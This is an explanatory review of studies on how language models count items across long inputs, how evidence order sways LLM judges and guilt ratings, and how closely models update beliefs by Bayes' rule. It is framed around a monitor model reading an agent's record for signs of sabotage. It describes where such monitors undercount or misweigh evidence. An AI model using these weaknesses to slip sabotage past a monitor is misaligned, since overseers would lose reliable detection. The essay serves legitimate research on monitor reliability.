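The direct answers were far from this. On average over the seven models, the first letters had slightly raised weights, most of the sequence had little weight, and the last letters had a lot. The curve is similar to the U-shaped one for planted facts, but its right side is much higher. A reader who counted only the last ten of the 40 letters, and guessed when they were tied, would choose the right letter about 64% of the time.

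The models' probabilities were hardly better than guesses. Xue and colleagues scored them by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct letter, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.69. The average for direct answers was worse than 0.69 in every condition except the two with the largest majorities, though a few confident mistakes can push the average above 0.69 even when a model usually chooses the correct letter. Scores were worse for longer sequences, even though their majorities were larger (33 to 27 in a sequence of 60, compared with 11 to 9 in a sequence of 20).

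Thinking improved the score at every length and majority, and made the weights nearly the same at all positions. In most of the trials the researchers inspected, the model went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts before answering, and in some it also checked them. When it answered, its attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones, but it also attended to the counts and conclusions it had written. The even weights therefore seem to come from the written counts, though the researchers didn't test this by altering them.

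Every model wrote markedly longer reasoning when there were more letters, whereas a larger majority shortened the reasoning only a little. A model that counts in writing, letter by letter, does about the same amount of work for a 24 to 16 split as for 21 to 19, although a person can see that the first is easier.

The researchers also tested whether practice with feedback would improve the models' direct answers. Each model played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation and was told after each game whether its answer was correct. Over the ten games, the answers became more confident but worse, and the last letter gained even more weight. The growing length of the conversation may partly explain this, since by the final games a smaller share of the models' attention went to the current game's letters.

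All seven models are either open-weight or among the smaller ones on the market, and none uses more than 12 billion parameters per token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the largest models' direct answers have the same fault. *The Position Curse* (2026) gave models whole lists in a single prompt and asked for the number of items. Qwen3.5-4B, which Xue and colleagues also tested, was right 96% of the time on lists of up to 20 items, and Qwen3.5-9B was always right. Counting everything is easier than comparing two interleaved counts, but spreading the letters over separate turns may also have made Xue and colleagues' task harder.

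### Does the model lack the total or fail to use it?

A direct answer may fail because the model never forms a total, or because it forms one and does not use it. Xue and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but could not rule out the second.

Other experiments support the second, at least for lists in a single prompt. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested seven open chat models on counting the words in a bracketed list. When a model answered wrongly, a linear probe (a simple formula fitted to the model's internal numbers) recovered the true count 85–96% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. Some models often answered an odd count with a nearby even number, while Llama tended to count too low. If so, combining can fail either when the model adds up the total or when it puts the total into its answer.

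*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) is the largest study of plain counting. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5's was 317. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to each model's limit and then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. In the six open models they examined internally, a signal in the early layers kept rising with the true count beyond the limit, but by the last layer it no longer did.

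Surprisingly, for 77 models that can run with or without thinking, the median change in counting capacity from turning it on was zero, although thinking used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. This seems to contradict the letter-counting study. The results probably differ because Xue and colleagues numbered every turn ("Step 17/40"), so the model could write down a count and know which letter came next. In a row of identical items, the model can't tie a note made halfway to a place in the row. Dai and Fan found that models could carry out other long tasks well beyond their counting capacity, as long as each intermediate result had a name the model could use to find it again.

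The entries in an agent's record differ and usually have times or page numbers, so a written count should work better there than on identical letters. Pooling also doesn't require an exact count, since missing one or two of the fifty signs does little harm. But some of the errors beyond the limit were much larger. When Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounted, its answer was often too low by exactly 100, which would remove 79 dB of evidence if each sign were worth 0.79 dB.

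### Counting things that need reading

Real evidence usually has to be read before anyone can count it. In *OOLONG*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built a test in which each item is easy to classify and the difficulty comes from the number of items. They took ten collections of short, human-labelled texts, including spam messages, news items and film reviews, and removed the few texts that two ordinary models both mislabelled. They then filled a model's context window with texts from one collection, adding a date and a user number to each. The labels are hidden, so the model has to infer them from the texts.

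Some questions ask for the most common label or the number of texts with a given label. Others ask about particular users, or about changes before and after a date. A window of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 1,400 news items, and the answers to many questions depend on all of them.

Answers that are words or dates must match exactly. Numbers earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^|correct number − answer|

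An answer that is off by one scores 75%, off by five 24%, and off by ten less than 6%. This harsh scoring is fair for pooling evidence, because each miscounted item shifts the log-odds by the same amount however many items there are. Ten miscounted signs of sabotage would change the odds by a factor of six, even in a long text where ten items may be less than 1% of the total.

Most of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested date from 2025. Their scores fell steeply with length:

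| Length in tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 47.8 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model above 50% at the longest of these lengths.

The researchers gave four models an easier version, with the correct label printed beside every text, to find out which step had failed. If misreading individual texts had caused the low scores, the printed labels should have raised them a lot, especially for long inputs, which contain more texts to misread. Scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger for longer inputs. GPT-5-nano gained no more than the stronger GPT-5 did. Labelling corresponds roughly to weighing, so the models failed mainly at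 finding the relevant items or combining them. The experiment doesn't separate these two steps, but a question such as "Which label is most common?" requires no search, because every text is relevant.

A second part of the test uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, which gave the researchers the correct totals. The items are scattered through conversation, and players sometimes revise what happened. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.7% on single episodes, which average 55,000 tokens, and 54.1% on three episodes together. GPT-5's score fell from 58.7% to 36.5%.

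### Why more thinking stopped helping

Writing out the count fixed the letter task, but here more reasoning helped mainly on short inputs. On those, GPT-5-nano scored higher with its "high" reasoning setting than with "low". The difference nearly disappeared beyond 64,000 tokens, and at 256,000 the high setting scored slightly worse.

Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the models run out of output tokens. Going through a text item by item takes at least a few tokens per item, so the reasoning gets longer as the input grows, while the maximum response length stays fixed. If a model writes ten tokens about each item, a single pass through 1,400 news items takes 14,000 tokens, and any checking adds more. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before giving an answer on 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's responses, 56% gave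 no answer, and about a quarter included reasoning about whether the task was possible at all.

Some models instead left many questions unanswered. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. A low score on this test can therefore mean that a model counted badly, ran out of tokens or didn't attempt the count, and only bad counting shows that it cannot add up evidence. The difference still matters to someone who relies on a monitor, because a missing answer is visible, unlike a wrong total.

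Running out of tokens was also the main cause of failure in a word puzzle from *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026). The model gets a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, which fill 128,000 tokens. Five consecutive strings in the list are in alphabetical order, and no other sorted run is as long. One version of the question asks the model to find a sorted run of five, and another asks for the longest sorted run. Both versions have the same answer, but to be sure that a run is the longest, the model has to check the whole list and remember the longest run so far.

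In further versions, the researchers added eight decoys, runs of five with just one neighbouring pair out of order. With each model's high reasoning setting and at most 16,000 tokens of output, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a sorted run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
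| Locate the run among eight scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Locate the run with the decoys clustered around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The drop from the first row to the second comes from having to take the whole list into account. The last two rows contain the same kind of decoys, so having to check candidates that are far apart is what makes the task nearly impossible. When the candidates are close together, they probably stand out as a region worth examining, and the model can compare them there.

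The output limit explains only part of these failures. Raising it from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's accuracy on the first task from 62% to 92%. But when Jain and Velingker then used shorter strings, fitting 60,000 of them into the same 128,000 tokens of input, accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. The number of items evidently matters separately from the length of the text. More reasoning within a fixed output limit could even lower accuracy. On the longest run, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 15% with low reasoning effort and 2% with high.

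This puzzle asks the model to find a maximum, and nothing in it resembles weak evidence. Finding a maximum is in one respect easier than adding, because the model can discard every run except the best so far. Since models struggle even with this, their difficulty with long tallies is less surprising.

### One document or many

Businesses often ask questions that need a tally, such as how many of their contracts expire this quarter. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) compared these aggregation questions with questions about single documents. Its test, RIKER, generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers are known in advance. A single-document question might ask for the monthly rent in one lease, while an aggregation question might ask how many leases a landlord has or what the total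 rent is across them.

Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 33 open models, all of them now at least a year old. Three of the larger ones gave these percentages of correct answers, with the single-document score first and the aggregation score second:

| Length in tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 / 92.6 | 94.0 / 80.8 | 88.8 / 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2 / 95.5 | 92.3 / 75.5 | 83.5 / 55.5 |
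| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.1 / 70.5 | 69.9 / 26.6 | not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the two Qwen models did at least as well on aggregation as on single documents. By 128,000 tokens, aggregation was clearly harder for all three models, and the gap widened at 200,000.

Roig concludes that reasoning across documents is fundamentally more difficult, but part of the gap could simply come from errors on individual documents accumulating. If a question requires four documents, and Qwen3-235B reads each one correctly 92.3% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all four correctly only 73% of the time. Even with no mistakes in adding up, its score would then be close to the actual 75.5%. For Llama-3.1-405B, the same calculation gives 24%, compared with an actual 26.6%. This crude calculation can't explain why Qwen3-235B did better on aggregation than on single documents at 32,000 tokens,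 so the two kinds of question must differ in other ways too. But it shows that small error rates on individual documents can look like a large failure to combine them when only a perfect total counts as correct. The longer collections also contain more documents (110, 369 and 637), so the typical question probably required adding up more items.

### Scores in late 2026

The 2025 scores on Oolong no longer describe the strongest models. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the Oolong tasks made from labelled texts. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 64% when it read the input directly, compared with 46% for GPT-5, though the two papers may not have used exactly the same questions. It scored 86% when it could use files and a command line to work on the text instead. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

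Models have improved at adding up many small items, but more slowly than on tests that mainly require finding information. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) describes RULER, the usual test of long inputs, as largely saturated for the leading models, while Oolong isn't. GPT-5.4's scores on Oolong began to fall at around 40,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can take in.

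The newest models make few errors on short tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models elementary problems that most people solve in about a minute, and the best five answered 96–98% of them correctly on a single attempt. Most of their errors involved images. These five also tried four versions of each problem, four times per version, and on average got all sixteen attempts right for only 86% of problems. A monitor that reads thousands of records will therefore make some elementary errors.

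One of the new tasks by Pham and colleagues comes closer to pooling evidence than a tally does. The model gets 700 memos containing 2,500 statements and has to name the 15 memos that conflict with the rest. No memo looks wrong by itself. For example, one lists Ms Lee as the teacher of Algebra 101, another gives her a class on Monday morning, and a third schedules the teacher of Algebra 101 for Friday afternoon. GPT-5.6 Sol named all 15 memos and no others in 44% of cases when it read them directly. The scoring allows no partial credit, so a model that identified each of the 15 correctly 95% of the time and flagged no others would get about the same score.

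## Does the order of the evidence change the verdict?

Many models change their verdicts when the order of the evidence is reversed, even when the material is too short to strain their capacity, such as a two-part case file or a pair of competing answers. The change was small when GPT-5.2 rated the guilt of criminal defendants, but large when models judged which of two similar summaries was better. Three model judges released in 2025 changed their choice on 24% to 53% of the pairs.

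### When order should matter

The order of the evidence does not change its total weight, even when the items are dependent, although it can change how much each item adds. Suppose two witnesses repeat the same rumour, worth 5 dB. Whoever speaks first adds 5 dB and the other adds nothing, so the total is 5 dB in either order.

Sometimes a later fact replaces an earlier one. If a log shows a backup at noon and its deletion at one o'clock, a reader should conclude that the backup no longer exists. The reader should reach the same conclusion if the log is printed in reverse, because only the order of the events matters. Models partly confuse when something happened with where it appears in the prompt. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), they generally resolved conflicts between an older and a newer source better when the newer one also came later in the prompt.

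### How people adjust their beliefs

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model, an influential explanation of order effects in people. As Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, summarize it, people who give an estimate after each item start from their current belief and adjust it. The stronger the belief, the more the same piece of contrary evidence lowers it. A simplified version has two rules:

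evidence in favour: new belief = old belief + f × (1 − old belief)

evidence against: new belief = old belief × (1 − a)

The numbers f and a run from 0 to 1 and measure the strength of the evidence. Suppose the belief starts at 50% and two opposite items each have a strength of 0.4. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. In the other order, it falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. Two equally strong opposite items should leave it at 50%.

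The gap between the two orders is f × a, here 16 points, whatever the starting belief. Two items on the same side produce no gap. An early test, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), fits this well. People showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the items were farther apart in value. Training for the task didn't remove the effect.

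The gap is negligible for one pair of weak items, but a block of weak items acts like a single strong one. In the earlier record, the 25 signs of sabotage and 25 equally strong signs of honesty cancel exactly. At even odds, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 closes about 9% of the distance to certainty. A reader who started at a 50% probability of sabotage and used the two rules with f = a = 0.09 would end near 9% if the signs of honesty came last and near 91% if the signs of sabotage did. This happens because the rules remove the same share of a belief however strong it is. At 90%, one sign of honesty should lower the probability by less than 2 points, but the rule lowers it by 8.

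Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted that in short, simple tasks, people would show recency when they answer after every item and primacy when they answer only at the end. For complex tasks such as legal cases, they predicted recency either way, because people who can't keep everything in mind adjust their judgment one item at a time.

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the order of evidence affects judgments of guilt, using a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons. Participants saw four pieces of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Those who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% on average when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Those who judged each side's evidence as a block showed no reliable order effect, contrary to the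 prediction.

The participants also said how likely each piece of evidence was if the defendant was guilty and if she was innocent. Their step-by-step updates roughly matched Bayes' rule applied to these answers. So the order seems to have distorted how they judged the strength of the evidence more than how they combined it.

### Guilt ratings in six criminal cases

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two language models six real but simplified Polish criminal cases. Each case opened with the charges, followed by an incriminating part and an exonerating part in either order. The model then rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In about half of the 720 trials per model, it also had to give an interim rating after the first part. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with the same cases, whose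 participants included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. The average final ratings were:

| | Single rating, incriminating part first | Single rating, incriminating part last | Interim rating too, incriminating part first | Interim rating too, incriminating part last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |

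Both models and the people rated guilt higher when the incriminating part came last. With a single rating, the gap was 1.23 points for GPT-4o, 0.84 for people and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. If the points on the scale are evenly spaced probabilities from 0% to 100%, GPT-5.2's gap equals very roughly half a deciban of evidence, less than one of the fifty signs of sabotage provides.

Asking for an interim rating widened all three gaps, to 1.80, 1.77 and 0.60 points. People's final ratings rose when the incriminating part came last and fell when that part came first. GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders, and GPT-5.2's rose only when the incriminating part came last.

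Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may be anchoring, meaning that their interim rating pulls their final rating towards it. That explanation fits GPT-4o poorly. When GPT-4o read the exonerating part first, it presumably gave a low interim rating, which should have lowered its final rating. Instead, its final ratings in that order were 1.27 points higher than without the interim question.

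The human results are also mixed. Qiao and Lagnado's participants who judged the evidence in blocks also gave a rating between the two sides' evidence, but they showed no reliable order effect. In the Polish cases, the same procedure more than doubled the order effect.

Changing the instructions helped little. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the gap by 0.32 points, but telling it to act as a legal expert or to be ready to justify its rating made no reliable difference. With GPT-5.2, the instruction to be ready to justify the rating increased the gap by 0.39 points, and the other two left it about the same. The models had to answer with only a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether written reasoning would have helped.

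In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided over three rounds whether to convict a defendant. Their conviction rates depended on the order of the evidence even with a prompt to update as Bayesians. Weak evidence that followed strong evidence lowered the rates sharply. If the weak evidence still pointed towards guilt, the models were doing something like averaging, which is a mistake because it makes fifty weak signs count no more than one.

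Reversing two parts of a case also changes how far each is from the question, so these experiments can't fully separate the effect of order from the effect of that distance. Several of the models that Igoe and colleagues tested on biology evidence responded most to a result that came first, so models don't always favor the latest evidence.

### Asking during the evidence or at the end

A monitor can score a record after every page or once at the end. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* (Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, 2026) compares asking for beliefs as the evidence arrives with asking only after all of it. The timing produced opposite positional biases in models and people, so predictions from human psychology, such as Hogarth and Einhorn's, don't simply carry over to models.

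Cekinmez and colleagues also found stronger biases in newer models than in their predecessors. This conflicts with the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 in the criminal cases, but that comparison covers only two models on one task. A developer who replaces a monitor's model with a newer one would have to retest for order effects.

People and models also differed in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which used judgments about men and women in different professions. Whether the man came first in the text had no significant effect on people's answers, but it had a large effect on the answers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

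A mathematical task provides a firmer standard for judging order effects. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model estimated an unknown function from a few observations given one at a time. Its results could change with the order of the observations, whereas a Gaussian process, a common statistical method for this job, reaches the same final state from the same observations in any order.

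In intensive care, the evidence changes over time and a clinician might want a running estimate. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, compared models' predictions for patients with and without a preceding judgment in the prompt. When the preceding judgment changed a prediction, it increased the error more often than it reduced it, and prompting did not fix this. With the current evidence held fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 points. Such influence is justified only if the earlier estimate reflects information missing from the current evidence, because otherwise the model is counting the same facts twice.

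### Two answers and a judge

Order effects are easiest to measure when a model judges two answers to the same question. The experimenter shows the model the pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. The verdict doesn't depend on the order if the same answer wins both times, but the two verdicts contradict each other if the answer in the same position wins both times. Choosing at random would produce such a contradiction on half of the pairs.

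*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts judges' preference for one position at up to 10–15 percentage points, but some judges have done far worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B, and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts.

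Order still affects the verdicts of newer models. Lech Mazur (2026) tested language models as judges of paired stories, and they picked the first story 63% of the time on average. They also rated a story 0.26 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale when it came first. GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting was the most sensitive to position, so a recent model can give unstable verdicts even when it reasons extensively.

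Other judges favor the summary shown second. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the pairs of summaries for which the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs, and its choices were split much more evenly between the two positions.

The layout of the prompt may explain much of this disagreement. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Judges tend to prefer longer summaries, so the researchers first brought all the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length. They then showed 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with the article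 after them. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same place twice:

| Judge | Article before: first place twice | Article before: second place twice | Article after: first place twice | Article after: second place twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
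| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Random variation between calls would make the two kinds of contradiction about equally common. They nearly were for GPT-OSS-120b with the article at the end, but most of the other cases are too lopsided to be explained by random variation. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found a related effect, in which models relied more on the claim just before the question.

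The same judge can favour the first position in one test and the second in another. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary, both in the table and in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions.

*Fragile Preferences* (2025) examines whether such biases merely break ties or distort real preferences. Zarei and colleagues lean towards the view that position breaks ties when a judge can hardly tell two summaries apart. But the pairs on which judges contradicted themselves were barely more alike than the others, with an average similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868, where 1 means identical. Surface similarity is a crude measure of how close two summaries are in quality, so this doesn't rule out tie-breaking.

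### Does averaging over both orders remove the bias?

In *DIAL* (2026), Cai, Fan and colleagues treat the order effect as a constant push that each judge gives to one of the two places:

log-odds of choosing answer A = score of A − score of B ± order effect

The order effect is added when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second, so it is negative for a judge that prefers the second position. On this account, the same effect can both distort preferences and break ties. It shifts the probability for every pair, but reverses the more likely verdict only when the two scores differ by less than the size of the effect.

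Suppose a judge's real preference for A is worth 5 dB, a probability of 76%, and its order effect is 10 dB. A then gets 15 dB (97%) when it comes first and −5 dB (24%) when it comes second. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 60%, which is less than 2 dB, while averaging the decibans gives exactly 5 dB. Averaging the probabilities therefore picks the right winner but loses more than half of the weight, which matters if the verdict is one item in a larger pool of evidence. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate each judge's order effect and subtract it. Their method depends on the order effect being about the same for every pair.

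Many judges output a verdict without a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual rule for these, which is to accept a verdict if it stays the same when the summaries are swapped and to record a tie otherwise. With the article first, this rule would turn 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's comparisons into ties. A reader of the final scores couldn't tell these from ties in which the judge found the summaries equally good.

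Verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped look coherent. Zarei and colleagues took sets of three summaries for which all three comparisons gave the same verdict in both orders, and looked for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At most 1.7% of the sets contained one. But in the worst case only 117 of 800 sets qualified, and nobody checked the verdicts against human ratings.

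Averages over many pairs can hide how unreliable individual verdicts are. The judges ranked the four summarizing models in much the same way, but they agreed only moderately on individual pairs, even with both orders pooled. Their agreement was between 0.29 and 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This level of agreement may be good enough for ranking models, but not for deciding which of two particular answers is better.

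Letting the judge declare a tie, by itself, raised the total share of inconsistent verdicts in six of the eight cases, because judges now also switched between naming a winner and declaring a tie. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's share of inconsistent verdicts rose from 53% to 70%, even though it hardly ever declared a tie.

Combining several methods worked better. The judges assessed separate criteria such as coherence and informativeness, wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing, and could declare a tie. Adding the analysis and the tie option to the same criteria reduced inconsistency by 44–65% in all eight cases. For GPT-4o-mini with the article last, inconsistency fell from 82.2% to 36.4%. But it named the same winner twice in only 8.9% of those comparisons, and in most of the rest it declared a tie both times. Much of the gain in consistency therefore came from declaring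 ties, which is correct only if the summaries are equally good.

Nobody can try every order of fifty items, since there are more than 10⁶⁴. *LLMs are Bayesian* (2025) found that averaging over k random orders reduces the spread caused by order roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so using four times as many orders halves it. Averaging evens out the weights of the items but does not restore weight that the model loses in every order. If a model always gives half weight to whichever thirty of fifty equally strong signs of sabotage come in the middle, shuffling them doesn't change the total weight, and its estimate of the probability of sabotage stays far too low.

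Averaging over both orders also doesn't remove effects that stay the same when the order is reversed. In the criminal cases, people's average rating over both orders was about 4.9 with an interim question and 5.0 without one. GPT-4o's average was 5.1 with the question and 4.2 without it.

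## Do models change their beliefs by the right amount?

A model can give the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in and still change its belief too much or too little. On the record with fifty signs of sabotage, doubling every weight would raise the probability from 48% to above 99.9%, which is as serious an error as halving every weight.

Models usually change their beliefs in the right direction, but they often change them by the wrong amount when they answer without reasoning first. Recent models that reason first come close to the exact answer if the problem states all the probabilities. Real evidence seldom comes with these probabilities, and when two strong models from mid-2026 were given real findings from biology, they overreacted to individual ones.

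### Learning the bias of a coin

A coin with an unknown bias provides a simple test with an exact answer. If every bias from 0% to 100% is equally probable at the start, the right prediction is:

chance of heads on the next flip = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model. A beta distribution describes the belief about the bias, and each flip is a Bernoulli trial, an event with two possible outcomes. The earlier example of eight heads in ten flips gives 9/12, or 75%. Another head raises this to 10/13, or 76.9%, while a tail lowers it to 9/13, or 69.2%. Each new flip changes the result less as the flips accumulate. After 80 heads in 100 flips, one more head adds only 0.2 percentage points.

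Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models often assign a higher probability to one side of a coin before the prompt includes any flips. Once the prompt included enough flips, the models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule. The remaining errors came mainly from the starting probabilities, not from the updates.

Samanta and colleagues got a less favourable result with seven open Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old and have 3 to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and read its prediction after every flip. The predictions for the three coins moved apart as they should, and more clearly in larger models. But the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models could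 also give visibly different predictions when the same flips came all in one prompt instead of one per turn.

The larger models' overshoot may not be entirely a mistake. The researchers prompted the models to predict the next flip and used the probability of the answer "heads" as each model's belief. Someone who is sure that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should predict heads every time, because that guess is right most often. A probability near 100% on "heads" could therefore reflect a sensible guess instead of an exaggerated belief.

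This explanation is harder to apply to another of their tasks, in which the model reads a person's film ratings, works out which of four types of viewer the person is, and predicts the rating of one more film. The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the exact ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100:

| Model | Type of viewer | Next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
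| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at recognising the viewer but worse at giving probabilities for the rating. Some gap between the models' probabilities and the exact ones was inevitable, because the models were shown only the average rating each type of viewer gave a film, while the exact calculation used the full spread of ratings. But models of all sizes had the same information, so this doesn't explain why the gap grew with size.

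### Comparing a model's updates with its own likelihoods

For most real questions, nobody can calculate the right update, so *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compares a model's updates with those implied by its own likelihoods. For two rival hypotheses and a sentence of evidence, the paper measures how probable the model finds the sentence after reading that the first hypothesis is true, and again after reading that the second is true. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is the implied change in the model's log-odds. The paper then measures how much the log-odds actually change after the model reads the evidence. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the implied and actual changes, here over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation.

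The coefficient rose with model size, from about 0.48 for a very small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. Its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91.

A correlation shows whether models change their beliefs more when they should, but not whether they change them enough. A model that makes every change half as large as it should can still have a correlation of 1. The slope of the line through the same points compares the size of the actual changes with the size the model's likelihoods imply. For the models listed in the paper, it was between 0.30 and 0.48, so when a model's likelihoods implied a change of 10 dB, the model changed its belief by only 3 to 5 dB on average.

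This looks like strong underreaction, but part of it may come from the method. The slope was lower when the models assigned lower probabilities to the evidence sentences, which suggests that the wording of the evidence affected the result. The probability of a whole sentence also depends on many details unrelated to the hypotheses, and random variation in the implied changes lowers the slope. None of the models had more than about 15 billion parameters or any training beyond predicting text, so the study is weak evidence about current chat models.

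### Updates shrink during long games

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used the same coefficient to track beliefs over time. In one game, a model plays repeatedly against an opponent who is one of two types. Both types choose between actions A and B, but with different probabilities. If one type plays A 70% of the time and the other 40%, every A has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, or 2.4 dB, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15.

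The researchers asked three open models for their beliefs about the opponent and also decoded beliefs from their activations with a linear probe. Early in the game, the decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones, but both became less consistent with it as the game went on. The coefficient for the decoded beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In a poker game and a game about finding a player with a hidden role, it fell that far by the third turn. In Llama 3.1 70B, the decoded updates were about the right size at first and too small later.

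The prompts were short and contained the full history, so the models had nothing else to remember. A model that averages the evidence instead of adding it would produce the same pattern, because the fifteenth item changes an average much less than the second does. Such a model would count the early signs in a long record properly but barely react to the later ones. However, the steepest decline was in the decoded beliefs, which users never see. All three models also have fewer than 100 billion parameters.

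### Reasoning when the problem states every probability

*From Prompts to Posteriors* shows how much reasoning can improve a model's updates. Its main test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins so that models can't rely on what they already know. The prompt describes eight classes of protein, gives the starting probability of each, and states exactly how likely every experimental result is for proteins with different properties. The model chooses up to six experiments, reads the results and gives a probability for each class. It still has to calculate, but it doesn't have to judge from experience how informative each experiment is.

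*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested five open models. When they answered directly, their probabilities were far from the exact ones after only a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did in its own run of experiments. The newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

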